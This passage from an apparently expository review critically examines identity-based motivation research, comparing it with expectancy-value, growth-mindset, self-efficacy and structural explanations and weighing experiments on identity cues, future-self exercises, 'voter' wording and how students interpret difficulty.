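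O'Leary and colleagues welcomed the identity-value model but thought it did not cover every way identity affects value. They picture goals as a hierarchy, with "be a good person" near the top and "eat healthily" near the bottom. A high goal can strengthen a lower one instead of adding a separate value to the sum. For Luis, wanting to be an engineer might make him care more about understanding algebra, so that he gets more satisfaction from each problem he solves.

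The identity-value model, like Oyserman's theory, can fit almost any choice after the fact, because a researcher can add attributes and adjust their weights. Berkman, Hutcherson and colleagues admit that this flexibility makes behaviour hard to predict, and say they would need a systematic list of the sources of value. Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring a student's weights in one set of choices and using them to predict the student's other choices.

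### Beliefs about ability

Luis may have stopped because of what he believes about mathematical ability. Carol Dweck, a psychologist at Stanford, uses "growth mindset" for the belief that people can develop their abilities, rather than having a fixed amount. If Luis thinks that some people have a head for maths and others don't, he will take ten minutes of failure as a sign that he lacks one, and more practice will look pointless. A student with a growth mindset could see the same ten minutes as an ordinary part of learning. This explanation competes directly with Oyserman's because it also concerns what people conclude from difficulty, but it doesn't involve identity.

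Albert Bandura's concept of self-efficacy is narrower. It is a person's belief that she can do what a particular task requires. Luis may believe that people can improve at maths and still doubt that he can solve this equation tonight. Bandura thought people draw such beliefs mostly from their own past successes and failures, but also from watching others, encouragement and bodily feelings such as tension.

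The effect of watching others gives "people like me" a different meaning. If nobody Luis knows has done well at algebra, and he sees himself as similar to them, their results are evidence about his own chances, just as survival statistics for people of the same age are evidence for a patient. On this reading, he was estimating his chances rather than asking whether algebra fits who he is, and showing him someone similar who succeeded would help by correcting that estimate. Many identity cues carry this kind of information, so an experiment that reminds students of successful people in their group cannot separate self-efficacy from identity-based motivation unless the researchers also measure how likely the students think they are to succeed.

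Oyserman's best reply concerns people who persist without much confidence. A student may expect to fail an exam but study for it anyway, because her parents gave up a great deal to send her to school and studying is what a good daughter does. Her identity can explain this in a way that her belief in her own ability cannot. Expectancy-value theory could explain it too, if the exam has enough attainment value for her. Growth mindset and self-efficacy are perhaps best understood as theories about how likely people think they are to succeed, which don't address whether success is worth the effort.

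Oyserman and colleagues report that scores on the difficulty scales correlate only weakly with measures of growth mindset and self-efficacy. This suggests that the scales measure something different, but it doesn't show which belief made a given student stop.

### When the obstacles are real

In all the explanations so far, the cause is in Luis's mind. Perhaps it is instead in his circumstances. He may have had three substitute maths teachers in two years and never learned to factorise, which the fourth problem requires. Perhaps nobody at home can help him, and he looks after his sister until nine. In that case he has judged his situation correctly, and teaching him that difficulty is a sign of importance might only make him spend longer on problems he can't solve. On this structural explanation, he needs a qualified teacher, a tutor and money for his family.

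The review by Oyserman and Lewis contains much of the evidence for this view. In almost all major American cities, low-income African American and Latino students attend schools where at least 90 per cent of the students are poor and belong to minorities. College graduates tend to settle near one another, and schools improve where they settle and decline where they leave. African American and Latino college students are as likely as White and Asian students to choose majors in science and technology, but only half as likely to finish a degree in them.

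Differences between racial groups also shrink when researchers compare families with similar resources. In a national sample that followed children from kindergarten to eighth grade, the gap in science scores shrank substantially after adjusting for parents' income, education and occupation. In other studies, the gap in college enrolment at age 22 disappears. Some analyses suggest that minority students would be slightly more likely than White students to enter four-year colleges if their families had similar resources. These analyses are correlational, and parents' education may affect how children see themselves as well as what their parents can pay for, but the results fit the view that resources matter a great deal.

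In the review, African American high-school students report at least as much engagement with school as White and Asian students, including coming to class, paying attention and doing their homework. But engagement goes with better marks among White and Asian students and not among African American students. This is awkward for any theory of motivation. If the same effort earns some students lower marks, they may reasonably expect less from it, and more motivation may not close the gap. However, these are students' own reports, and two students can do the same amount of homework in very different ways.

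Other evidence suggests that students sometimes misjudge their position. Low-performing students often overestimate how much they know and spend too little time on hard problems. Oyserman and Lewis argue that this is especially likely in schools where few classmates work at a higher level, because nobody shows students how much effort success takes. Luis might have closed his notebook because he thought three problems out of twelve were plenty. Even a student who judges the odds of success correctly may underestimate the value of education. The median weekly wage of Americans with a bachelor's degree is almost double that of Americans who stopped at high school.

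In Oyserman and Lewis's model, structural causes such as poverty, segregation and stigma affect students' results both directly and through identity-based motivation. They think much of the effect is probably indirect. Because changing these structures requires large, long and expensive programmes, they propose trying to change what students think is possible for people like them.

Bi and Oyserman ran an experiment in a poor part of rural China, where about four in ten of the children had parents who had gone elsewhere to find work. Before measuring the children's beliefs and possible identities, the researchers asked some of them whether their parents had left them behind. They asked the others afterwards. Children who got the question first were more fatalistic and described fewer possible identities that came with strategies. The order of the questions did not change the children's circumstances,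 so circumstances alone cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured what children wrote in one sitting, so it does not show how much of the lasting harm of poverty works this way.

A study that randomly assigned low-income minority students to classrooms gives more ambiguous support. Students who started with high marks did worse when their classmates' average was higher. Oyserman and Lewis infer that students compared themselves with their classmates and decided whether schoolwork was for them. The study did not measure identity, and lower self-efficacy would explain the result equally well. The result does suggest that higher-achieving classmates, which a structural reformer might expect to help, can discourage some students.

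Even if social structure works partly through perception, that part of its effect may be small, and Oyserman and Lewis do not estimate its size. A student's surroundings may also make him pessimistic again after an intervention ends, unless he has learned something lasting in the meantime, such as how to factorise.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Luis may have stopped for several of these reasons at once, and if he did more homework after being reminded of his identity, that would be consistent with most of them. Experiments are more informative when they change one thing and hold the rest constant. The predictions below are inferences from each account, and its supporters might dispute some of them.

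| What changes | Identity-based motivation | Expectancy-value theory | Identity-value model | Growth mindset and self-efficacy | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cue makes algebra feel like something "people like me" do, but gives no information about ability** | More effort, mainly on hard problems, because difficulty now signals importance | More effort if students rate algebra as worth more | More effort through higher value; a payment could do the same | Little change, because beliefs about ability stay the same | Little lasting change in marks |
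| **Students learn that ability grows with practice, but algebra still feels like something for other people** | Little change | More effort if they now expect to succeed | More effort only if algebra gains value or feels less costly | More effort | Little change without better teaching |
| **Students learn that their odds are worse than they thought** | Smaller drop in effort among those who think algebra important | Larger drop among those who think it important | Similar drop in both groups, if the odds are a separate item in the sum | Drop wherever confidence falls | Drop only if the news corrects a mistake |
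| **A question reminds students of an obstacle that has not changed** | Less effort if the reminder makes school feel less possible for people like them | Less effort only if expected odds or worth fall | Less effort only if the value of algebra falls | Less effort only if confidence falls | No change |
| **A good tutor arrives, and identity cues stay the same** | Smaller gains for students who feel that algebra is not for them, who may not use the help | More effort as the odds improve | More effort as the work costs less | More effort once students begin to succeed | Better marks, most of all for students who had the least help |

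## Whether a change of situation changes identity and action

To test whether situations shape identity, researchers give people slightly different cues and compare how they then describe themselves and what they do. They assign the cues at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike in wealth, ability and upbringing. Researchers usually express the result as an effect size, d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. They also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the cue had no effect, and usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

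### Graphs about men and women

Girls get better marks than boys in American schools, and one boy told a newspaper, "Maybe not doing your work is a sign of being cool." Elmore and Oyserman (2012), in *If 'we' can succeed, 'I' can too*, tested whether a cue could change what being a boy or a girl implies about school. They gave booklets to 149 eighth graders, most from low-income families, at a Detroit-area middle school. Each booklet contained one of four graphs of Michigan census data. One graph showed that men earn more than women, which linked success to boys. Another showed that women are more likely to finish high school, which linked it to girls. The other two showed income or graduation rates without mentioning sex.

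The children then listed what they expected to be like next year and what they wanted to avoid. They combined the numbers 2, 3 and 7 in as many ways as they could to make 36, and the researchers counted their attempts as a measure of effort. Finally, the children guessed how far they would go in school and how much they would earn, compared with the average American.

Children whose graph linked success to their own sex listed about 3.8 school-focused possible identities, compared with 2.6 to 3.3 in the other groups. They also expected more schooling and money. Both differences were significant. Elmore and Oyserman do not report d, but their statistics imply that it was about 0.4 if a quarter of the children saw a matching graph, which is likely under random assignment.

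The evidence on effort is weaker. Across all the children, the difference in attempts at the maths task was not significant. Boys averaged 4.2 attempts after seeing that men earn more and 2.3 after seeing that women graduate more often. Girls averaged 3.1 after the graph that favoured them and 2.3 after the one that didn't. Elmore and Oyserman found a significant effect only for boys, and suggest that the task may have been too easy for girls or that boys are more sensitive to cues about gender. But they report no test of whether the sexes differed on this measure, and only about 17 boys would have seen the graph that favoured them. The difference between boys and girls may therefore be due to chance.

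Expectancy-value theory can explain part of this. A boy who learns that men earn more has reason to expect a higher income himself. It is less clear why that would make him try harder at a number puzzle.

The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about the content of identity. The researchers didn't ask the children what being a boy or a girl meant to them. They inferred from the number of school-related answers that this meaning had changed, but a graph that only made success easier to think about could also have produced those answers. That explanation would fit the older idea that situations only remind people of who they are.

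### An adulthood near or far away

Nurra and Oyserman (2018), in *From future self to current action*, tried to change how close children feel to their adult selves. In five experiments with 641 students in French schools, they varied a few words in the instructions. In the most common version, some students read that "being an adult is near to the present because it arrives soon", and others read that it is far away because it takes a long time. All the students then described the adult they wanted to become.

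| Students | What the cue varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **65 sixth graders** | Adulthood near or far | Choice among pairs of circles that overlap more or less, labelled "me now" and "future me" | More overlap with "near" (d = 0.62) |
| **74 twelfth graders** | Adult self described in the first or third person | Same circles | More overlap with first person (d = 0.47) |
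| **116 fourth and fifth graders** | Adulthood near or far | Shapes identified in a geometry exercise, out of five already taught | 3.03 with "near", 2.76 with "far" (d = 0.46) |
| **173 twelfth graders** | Adult self as the same person or a different one | Marks in the main subject three months later, out of 20 | 11.45 with "same", 10.69 with "different" (d = 0.31) |
| **213 sixth and seventh graders** | Adulthood near or far | Timed test of attention | Higher with "near", but only among students who saw school as the path to their adult self (d = 0.31) |

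The geometry exercise is the most persuasive of these. The regular teacher handed it out after the researchers had collected the questionnaires and left the room, so the children had little reason to connect it with the questionnaires or to try to please the researchers.

The circle results are easier to explain away, because a child who has just read that adulthood is near may choose overlapping circles simply to agree with the instructions. The sixth graders also rated how vividly they imagined their adult selves, and the "near" group scored higher (d = 0.68). But two of the four statements on that scale were about the adult self feeling close or arriving soon, which is almost what that group had just read. The twelfth graders rated only the other two statements, about being able to explain exactly what they wanted to become, and the cue had no effect on their ratings. Their cue was also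 different, so this comparison isn't decisive.

The result for marks would be remarkable if it held up, because the cue was one page in a careers session, but it was only just significant (p = 0.044). Neither group differed significantly from a third group that received no cue, and the benefit had gone by the next marking period. The analysis also adjusted for students' answers about how hard they were working, which they gave after seeing the cue and which the cue may have changed. Adjusting for marks from before the experiment would have been safer.

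Among the students who received no cue, those who felt more connected to their adult selves did not get better marks. Nurra and Oyserman conclude that connection helps only when something makes it seem relevant to school. The result fits the theory, but it would also be expected if connection made no difference.

In her 2024 review, Oyserman presents these experiments as evidence that situations change how certain people are of an identity. The students reported how connected they felt to their adult selves and how vividly they imagined them. Both may go with certainty, but neither is the same as certainty. For example, someone can vividly imagine becoming an actor and still doubt that it will happen.

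### Hopes and fears about college

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether hopes or fears motivate people more. In one, students worked harder after imagining their best future self than after imagining their worst. In another, people made more plans to exercise after imagining an unhealthy self than after imagining a healthy one. In *The Context-Sensitive Future Self*, Oyserman, Destin and Novin (2015) proposed that hopes motivate people when success looks likely and fears motivate them when failure looks likely.

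In four experiments, undergraduates at the University of Michigan first read a message about college. In the first version, they read either that enrolling was a step towards "continued academic success" or that graduates faced "declining trends" in earnings and graduate study. They then wrote about a self they wanted to become during college or one they wanted to avoid.

Neither the message nor the type of self made a significant difference alone, but the combination did. Students whose writing matched the message thought they were more likely to take extra steps such as finding a tutor (213 students, d = 0.31), planned more hours of academic work that week (159 students, d = 0.38) and planned to start preparing for final exams earlier (119 students after exclusions, d = 0.39). In the last experiment, with 127 students, matched students agreed more that difficulty means schoolwork is for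 them (d = 0.41), but matching did not change their agreement that difficulty means schoolwork is not for them.

The planned hours did not support the two halves of the claim equally. Among students who had read the discouraging message, those who wrote about a feared self planned 47 hours and those who wrote about a hoped-for self planned 38. After the encouraging message, the two groups planned nearly the same number, 39 and 41 respectively. Both halves were significant only when the researchers pooled the four experiments.

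These outcomes are all plans or opinions. Oyserman later wrote that students in the matching conditions "engaged more with schoolwork", but nobody recorded whether they studied more. A mismatch might also have made the exercise less convincing. A student who has just read that college often ends in disappointment may find it odd to be asked about her hopes and may answer the remaining questions with less enthusiasm.

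### Healthy habits and "people like us"

The research on health came before these school experiments and began with discussion groups in which American Indian, Mexican American and African American students described exercising, eating salad and counting calories as things White people do. They said that eating fast food together helped them relax and feel connected, and the researchers' working title was "McDonald's and I Are One".

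Seven studies followed. In one, low-income and minority eighth graders did worse on a quiz about healthy behaviour if they answered questions about their race and social class before the quiz rather than after it. In a similar experiment, children who answered these questions first were more fatalistic about their future health. Answering a few questions can't remove what a child knows about healthy behaviour, so the questions must have affected what came to mind or how hard the children tried.

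Oyserman and colleagues explain these results by identity, but stereotype threat could also explain the quiz result. Stereotype threat is the tendency to do worse on a test when reminded of a belief that one's group does badly. It would explain the fatalism result less well, because fatalism is an attitude rather than test performance.

In the later experiments, the reminder harmed only people who saw unhealthy habits as typical of their own group. This is the best evidence in the series that identity matters, since a reminder that merely put people in a bad mood should have affected everyone. However, the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it at random, so people who held it may have differed in other ways, such as having more relatives in poor health.

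In the listing task, American Indian adults had to think of many or few similarities between themselves and White middle-class Americans. In 2007, Oyserman and colleagues described the task as changing how different people felt from the rest of American society. In 2024, Oyserman described it as showing that a feeling of difficulty carries over from one task to the next. An experiment could test these explanations by comparing this task with one in which people list many rivers. Struggling to list rivers should also make people less sure that healthy habits suit them if difficulty is enough, but should have no effect if feeling different is what matters.

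### Small samples from one research group

These studies were too small to reliably detect effects of the size they found. Based on pilot work, Nurra and Oyserman planned for an effect of about d = 0.6, which requires about 36 students per group. The effects they found on schoolwork were smaller, between 0.31 and 0.46. An experiment with about 56 students per group, like the one on marks, would detect a true effect of 0.31 less than 40% of the time. When an experiment this small does find a significant effect, it usually overstates it, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance.

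The four college experiments raise a related doubt, because the p-values for their main results all fell between 0.018 and 0.041. If the true effects were the same size as reported, each experiment would have had roughly a 55 to 65 per cent chance of reaching significance, and all four would have done so only about one time in eight. The researchers may have been lucky, or they may have tried other measures or analyses that they did not report, which was common and often innocent in psychology at the time.

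Preregistration would help to rule this out. To preregister a study, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before they see the results, so they cannot choose the most favourable analysis afterwards. None of the school and college papers mentions preregistration. The health studies used one-tailed tests throughout, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers had predicted the direction, so this is defensible, but it halves the p-value and so makes significance easier to reach.

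Oyserman is an author of all these papers. No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of the graph, near-or-far or college experiments, or of the listing task, and her 2024 summary of them cites none. Other researchers have often failed to find the original effect when they repeated well-known priming experiments, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change behaviour without people noticing its influence.

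The papers fairly consistently support the claim that a cue can change what people write about themselves a few minutes later. They give much less support to the claim that it changes what people do. The main evidence for a change in action comes from a number puzzle, a geometry exercise, an attention test and one set of marks, and the effects were often limited to some of the students.

### A future-self exercise in online courses

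*Future Identity as a Support for College Motivation and Success* (Destin, Silverman and Braslow, 2022), led by a frequent co-author of Oyserman's, tested a longer exercise on many more people. It reports two preregistered experiments at a mainly online university, where the students were about 32 on average. Students watched a one-minute video of a graduation ceremony and imagined receiving their own diploma. They described the good future they had reached and a bad one they had avoided. They then wrote a letter from their future self to their present self, with advice such as setting fixed times for schoolwork.

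In the first experiment, with 1,042 students in introductory maths, those who did the exercise finished with an average grade of 78 out of 100, against 70 for those who did not (a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). More of them also completed the course and enrolled for the next term (77 per cent against 68).

But the researchers assigned the exercise to whole class sections, so better teachers in a few sections could produce such a gap. The analysis allowed for differences between the two courses but not between sections, so the p-value (below 0.001) overstates how certain the result is. The exercise also had no detectable effect on how students interpreted difficulty, although the theory says it should work by changing that interpretation.

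The second experiment was better designed. The researchers assigned 2,515 students individually, gave the comparison group a writing task about the previous day, and measured everyone's beliefs before and after. This time the exercise had no significant direct effect on grades or on whether students continued. An experiment of this size would detect a three-point rise more than 90% of the time, so a gain as large as the earlier eight points is very unlikely.

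Students who did the exercise became less likely to read difficulty as a sign of impossibility and more confident that people can improve their position in society. These effects were statistically significant but tiny, with a d of about 0.08. The students' tendency to read difficulty as a sign of importance did not change.

Destin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the exercise helped students indirectly. They multiplied its effect on each belief by the relationship between that belief and grades, and the products were statistically significant. But they randomised the exercise, not the beliefs. Students who doubt that difficult work is possible for them may get lower grades because they lack preparation, and if so, changing the belief would not raise their grades. Destin and colleagues suggest that an indirect effect may be more reliable than a direct one, but a college that wants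 better grades has little reason to agree, because grades did not detectably improve in the better experiment.

### "Vote" or "be a voter"

The most thorough independent test of an identity cue is *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011), in which people took a brief survey shortly before an election. One version asked about voting, and the other asked the same questions about being a voter. The researchers reasoned that people would want to become the kind of person the noun describes. This idea closely resembles action-readiness, but the team, which included Carol Dweck, worked separately from Oyserman. The wording has an advantage over a graph of men's earnings because it gives people no information about their abilities or prospects.

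The team checked official records to see who had voted. Among 88 people in California in 2008, turnout was about 14 percentage points higher when the wording was "voter" rather than "vote". Among 214 people in New Jersey in 2009, it was about 11 points higher. These effects are far larger than an ordinary reminder to vote usually achieves, and the samples were small.

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*. Turnout was about the same with both wordings. Both surveys also did less to raise turnout than a much shorter, standard message encouraging people to vote.

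Bryan, Walton and Dweck replied that this had not been a fair replication because Gerber's team had used primary elections, which attract less interest than the contests in the original study. If hardly anyone around you cares about an election, being a voter in it may not be an identity worth claiming. This objection is reasonable and fits dynamic construction. Gerber and two colleagues then ran another large experiment, published in 2018, in elections for governor, which were chosen to be closer to the original conditions. They again found no evidence that the noun raised turnout. The following year, Bryan and two co-authors reanalysed those data and argued that the failure depended on how Gerber's team had analysed them.

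The dispute is now about statistical choices, which outsiders will find hard to judge. Even so, an effect of 11 to 14 points now looks very unlikely. A smaller effect that appears only in some elections remains possible, but Bryan and his colleagues proposed the importance of the election as an explanation after the first replication had failed. Their case would be stronger if they predicted which elections the noun should work in and how large the effect should be, then ran an experiment large enough to detect it.

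## Whether the meaning given to difficulty changes effort

While the experiments on identity cues tried to change how people thought of themselves, others try to change what people conclude when a task feels hard. Researchers have to measure that conclusion, change it for some participants but not others, and compare how hard the groups work.

### Measuring how people interpret difficulty

Fisher and Oyserman developed two four-item scales, one for difficulty-as-importance and one for difficulty-as-impossibility. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One difficulty-as-importance item is "If a task feels difficult, my gut says that it really matters for me." The matching difficulty-as-impossibility item ends with "it may be impossible for me." Another pair describes goals that feel difficult to attain as either "probably worth my effort" or "probably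 out of my reach".

Oyserman's report that the two scales are uncorrelated roughly holds in later American data. *Identity-based motivation is context-dependent (state-like) and trait-like* (Burbidge and Oyserman, 2025), a preprint covering five studies of American students, reports correlations between −0.21 and 0.10. The scales may be less independent elsewhere. *Believing that difficulty signals importance improves school outcomes* (Burbidge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations between −0.45 and −0.50 among 818 twelve-year-olds in Guangdong, China, who answered a translation of an older pair of scales. The translation may be partly responsible, because one of the Chinese importance items begins by stating that good results require real hard work, and a child who agrees with that probably won't agree that difficulty is a reason to do something else.

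The older scales, which researchers still use with schoolchildren, have another problem. One impossibility item says that if a task feels too difficult, "I should move on to something else." The item describes giving up as well as the reason for it, so children who give up easily may agree with it whatever they think difficulty means.

*Guiding People to Interpret Their Experienced Difficulty as Importance* (Oyserman, Elmore and colleagues, 2018) reports that the difficulty-as-importance and difficulty-as-impossibility scales correlated with measures of growth mindset, self-efficacy and grit (persistence toward long-term goals) no more strongly than those measures correlated with one another. The impossibility scale overlaps with them more than the importance scale does. According to Burbidge and Oyserman, growth mindset did not correlate with difficulty-as-importance and had a small to moderate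 correlation with difficulty-as-impossibility. People who score high on difficulty-as-impossibility also tend to have lower self-esteem and less optimism. The impossibility scale therefore seems to partly measure how confident someone is, while the importance scale seems to measure something the other questionnaires miss.

Burbidge and Oyserman also say that nobody had measured how often people draw these conclusions in everyday life. They asked 986 undergraduates how often they had each experience, and the typical answer was a few times a month. Some students may only have recognised the idea when they read it in the question.

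### What people agree with and what comes to mind

The same undergraduates averaged 4.15 out of 6 on the importance statements and 2.53 on the impossibility statements. As Burbidge and Oyserman describe, O'Donnell and colleagues used three methods in 2023 to test which interpretation of difficulty comes to mind more readily. They asked people what words they associated with difficulty, tested how strongly people linked it with importance or impossibility, and had people sort its definitions and synonyms into those two groups. Americans leaned towards impossibility with all three methods, while people in China and India did not.

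People in Western countries also agree more with the impossibility statements than people in China, India, Iran and Turkey do, though the importance statements show no such gap. Burbidge and colleagues mention a Chinese expression, "eating bitter", for the hardship people accept on the way to success. The twelve-year-olds in Guangdong averaged 4.27 out of 5 for importance and 1.75 for impossibility, while American school students answering the English version averaged 3.37 and 2.49. Culture is a plausible explanation, but words for difficulty may also have different connotations in different languages, and the children may have differed in how well they did at school.

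The gap between what Americans agree with and what comes to mind matters if, as Oyserman holds, people act on whichever interpretation of difficulty is on their mind, even one they would reject if asked. A student could disagree with every impossibility statement and still put her homework away as if she believed them. If Oyserman is right, researchers should be able to change how hard students work by changing which interpretation comes to mind.

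### Two ways of bringing an interpretation to mind

In *Just Not Worth My Time*, Smith and Oyserman (2015) had each student read either that difficulty with a school task can signal importance or that it can signal impossibility, and then mark how often they had felt this in the past month. The researchers also varied the response scale. For some students it ran from once or twice to 11 or more times, and for others from 10 or fewer times to 31 or more. A student who remembered eight occasions would be near the top of the first scale and at the bottom of the second, so she might conclude from the first that she felt this more often than other people, and from the second that she felt it less often. They expected students to be motivated if they seemed to see difficulty as importance more often than others, or as impossibility less often.

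Oyserman and colleagues used a simpler method in 2018. One group of students rated four statements such as "My gut tells me that if it feels difficult, it is important for me". The other group rated the same statements with "impossible" in place of "important". People have to think about a statement to rate it, which should bring its interpretation of difficulty to mind. The researchers could also use the ratings to check whether the statements affected only the students who agreed with them.

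The first three experiments below come from Smith and Oyserman and the other four from Oyserman and colleagues.

| Students | Method | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **121 at colleges around Los Angeles** | Recall | Four answers about how much classes matter and plans to study | Higher in the groups expected to be motivated, but not significantly (d = 0.34, p = 0.07) |
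| **104 at the University of Michigan** | Recall, with a clearer question | Same answers | Higher in those groups (d = 0.68, p = 0.001) |
| **292 in introductory psychology** | Recall | Seconds spent on each puzzle in a reasoning test | 38.9 in those groups, 34.6 in the others (d = 0.23, p = 0.051) |
| **129 at the University of Michigan** | Statements | Correct answers per minute on the same test | 1.24 with "important", 1.00 with "impossible" (d = 0.40, p = 0.023) |
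| **163 sixth graders at a low-income school** | Statements, or none | Quality of an essay, from 1 to 4 | No significant difference before adjustments; afterwards 2.58 with "important", 2.38 with "impossible", 2.29 with none |
| **110 at the University of Michigan** | Statements | Share of possible selves and strategies that concerned school | 44% with "important", 37% with "impossible" (p = 0.006) |
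| **189 at the University of Southern California** | Statements, or none (preregistered) | Same share | 33% with "important", 34% with "impossible", 40% with none |

### Working longer and scoring higher

Only the third experiment measured effort as time spent working, using a short form of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. The extra 4.3 seconds per puzzle add up to about 50 seconds on a test that took seven or eight minutes. The experiment would have needed about 600 students, twice as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small.

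Students who spent longer on the puzzles generally got more of them right (a correlation of 0.61), yet the groups that spent longer did not score higher. Smith and Oyserman argue that the exercise raised scores indirectly by increasing the time students spent. As in the online courses, this inference rests on a correlation. Stronger students may spend longer on a puzzle because they can see they are making progress, in which case getting weaker students to spend longer would help less than the correlation suggests.

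The fourth experiment used the same test. Students who had rated the "important" statements got 53 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 43 per cent in the other group. Dividing the average number they got right by their average rate gives a rough estimate of five minutes for both groups. The first group may have concentrated harder, but they do not seem to have worked longer. The earlier experiment with this test found that students spent more time but did not score better. The fourth experiment had no group without statements, so it can't show whether "important" helped students or "impossible" harmed them.

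With the recall method, a student may also learn that she finds schoolwork impossible more often than other people do. That gives her a reason to doubt her ability, so lower self-efficacy would explain why she stops sooner. The statements avoid this problem because they include no comparison with other students.

### The sixth graders' essays

The essay experiment took place at a Detroit-area middle school and used a practice version of the state writing test, so the outcome was closer to ordinary schoolwork than a pattern puzzle would be. The statements made no significant difference until the researchers adjusted for sex, expected marks, how hard students said they had tried, and the number of words and sentences they wrote. The statements could have changed any of these except sex. Essay length is also one of the best signs of effort, so if the "important" statements had led children to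 write more, adjusting for length would have removed part of the effect the experiment was meant to detect.

Students who read the "impossible" statements said they had tried harder (4.07 out of 5) than those who read the "important" ones (3.61) or none (3.57). Oyserman and colleagues suggest that thinking about impossibility made ordinary effort feel like a strain. But these students may actually have tried harder, which would contradict the theory.

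The children who read no statements wrote about as well as those who read that difficulty means impossibility. Oyserman and colleagues infer that low-income students may interpret difficulty that way by default. *An Identity-Based Motivation Perspective On How Students Make Sense of Difficulty*, a conference abstract, reports a similar result for 129 seventh and eighth graders near Detroit who did a maths task. It also reports that 56 Yemeni and Yemeni American children did better at maths after the researchers presented difficulty as a sign of importance, although it gives no effect sizes.

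These results are weak evidence about what the children were thinking. The essay experiment had only 50 to 60 children in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the "impossible" group and the group without statements. Two groups can also write equally good essays for different reasons. Other evidence does suggest that children at this school are more likely to take difficulty as a sign of impossibility. About 37 per cent of the sixth graders who rated the impossibility statements agreed with them, compared with 3 to 5 per cent of the undergraduates.

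### A result that did not repeat

The last two experiments in the table measured what students hoped or feared to become in the next year, and what they were doing about it. After the result at Michigan, the researchers preregistered a replication at the University of Southern California and added a group that read no statements. The "important" group there did no better than the "impossible" group, and students who read no statements wrote the most about school. In the preregistered analysis, the "important" group wrote significantly less about school than the other two groups combined. That difference was no longer significant in an unplanned analysis that adjusted for sex and removed four outliers.

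Oyserman and colleagues suggest that a reminder of importance may not help students at a very selective university. Efthymiadou, Gonida and Kiosseoglou (2025), in *Academic Possible Selves, Motivational Beliefs, and Self-Regulation Among Adolescents*, cite an experiment that gives this some support, because community college students benefited more than university students. But Michigan is selective too. Perhaps any statement about difficulty turned some students' thoughts away from school. The "important" group wrote just as little about school as the difficulty-as-impossibility group, so this experiment gives no reason to blame one interpretation more than the other, although Oyserman and colleagues write that difficulty-as-impossibility "definitely undermines identities".

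Two earlier papers reported more favourable results. Elmore and colleagues found in 2016 that students did better on the Raven's test when they had difficulty-as-importance in mind. Aelenei, Lewis and Oyserman found that such students were more certain of their academic identities. But in both papers, when the method was obvious enough to make students wonder why they were thinking about an interpretation, only those who accepted the encouraging message benefited. In the 2018 experiments with undergraduates, where the method was less obvious, whether students agreed with the message usually made no difference. If this pattern is real, a teacher who tells a class that difficult work is important may not help the students who most need to hear it.

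### Whether belief or confidence comes first

The experiments show what happens within minutes, whereas Burbidge and colleagues followed their Chinese pupils for two months as they moved from primary to secondary school. The pupils completed surveys a month before a placement test, on the day they learned their results, and after they knew which school they would attend. Each time, they rated how they interpreted difficulty and how certain they were of doing well at school in the coming year.

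To see which belief came first, the researchers examined whether a pupil's score on one belief predicted a later change in the other. If two pupils are equally certain of doing well at the first survey, but the one who believes more strongly that difficulty signals importance is more certain at the second, that belief may have increased her certainty.

Difficulty-as-importance and pupils' certainty of doing well each weakly predicted the other over time. A pupil one standard deviation higher on difficulty-as-importance was later about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations more certain of doing well, and a pupil one standard deviation more certain later scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher on difficulty-as-importance. This fits the loop that Oyserman describes. Certainty also predicted lower later scores on difficulty-as-impossibility, but those scores did not predict later certainty. Pupils seem to have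 lost confidence before they began to read difficulty as a sign of impossibility.

The paper's title says that believing difficulty signals importance "improves school outcomes", but its analysis doesn't show this. Neither interpretation predicted pupils' placement test scores after the researchers adjusted for earlier marks, though those marks had a correlation of 0.93 with the test scores, which left little variation for any belief to explain. The study also had no later test to show whether pupils who had become more certain then did better.

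The order of events may also be misleading, because some children are always more confident than others, and this kind of analysis can make that lasting difference look like the influence of one belief on another. The researchers say that a better method would have required a third measure of achievement, and that they did not test a causal process experimentally. They also had to estimate many answers statistically, because only 60 per cent of the pupils completed the last survey.

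### Stable beliefs and passing ones

Burbidge and Oyserman wrote in 2025 that nobody had directly tested several core predictions of the theory. One was that people's interpretations of difficulty are partly stable and partly vary with the situation. They estimated the stable part as the share of variation in scores that came from differences between people. Among 733 American school students who answered up to three surveys, this share was 45 per cent for difficulty-as-importance and 42 per cent for difficulty-as-impossibility. Among 260 undergraduates who kept a diary for two weeks, the shares were 59 and 46 per cent. The remaining variation is partly real change and partly random error.

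In the diary study, students reported each evening whether they had done schoolwork "the hard way", for example by taking notes. They were more likely to say yes on days when they agreed with difficulty-as-importance more than usual. On days when they agreed with difficulty-as-impossibility more than usual, they felt worse about themselves and less able to reach their goals, but they were not significantly less likely to report working the hard way.

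This is some of the best evidence that difficulty-as-importance goes with effort in ordinary life. But students answered all the questions on the same evening, so it is hard to tell which came first. One daily importance item says that a difficult goal "was worth my effort". A student who had just spent three hours on an essay might well agree, whatever she had thought before she started.

In another study in the preprint, students who scored higher on difficulty-as-impossibility chose fewer hard puzzles. About nine days after answering the scales, 216 undergraduates each put together a set of ten word puzzles, choosing how many should be hard. The researchers had told them that hard puzzles were especially useful for building skills that help with grades. Students included 3.8 hard puzzles on average, and 0.35 fewer for each extra point on the impossibility scale. Their importance scores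 were not significantly related to the number they chose. Students who are bad at word puzzles might score high on impossibility and also choose easy puzzles, so a test of puzzle skill would have helped rule out this explanation.

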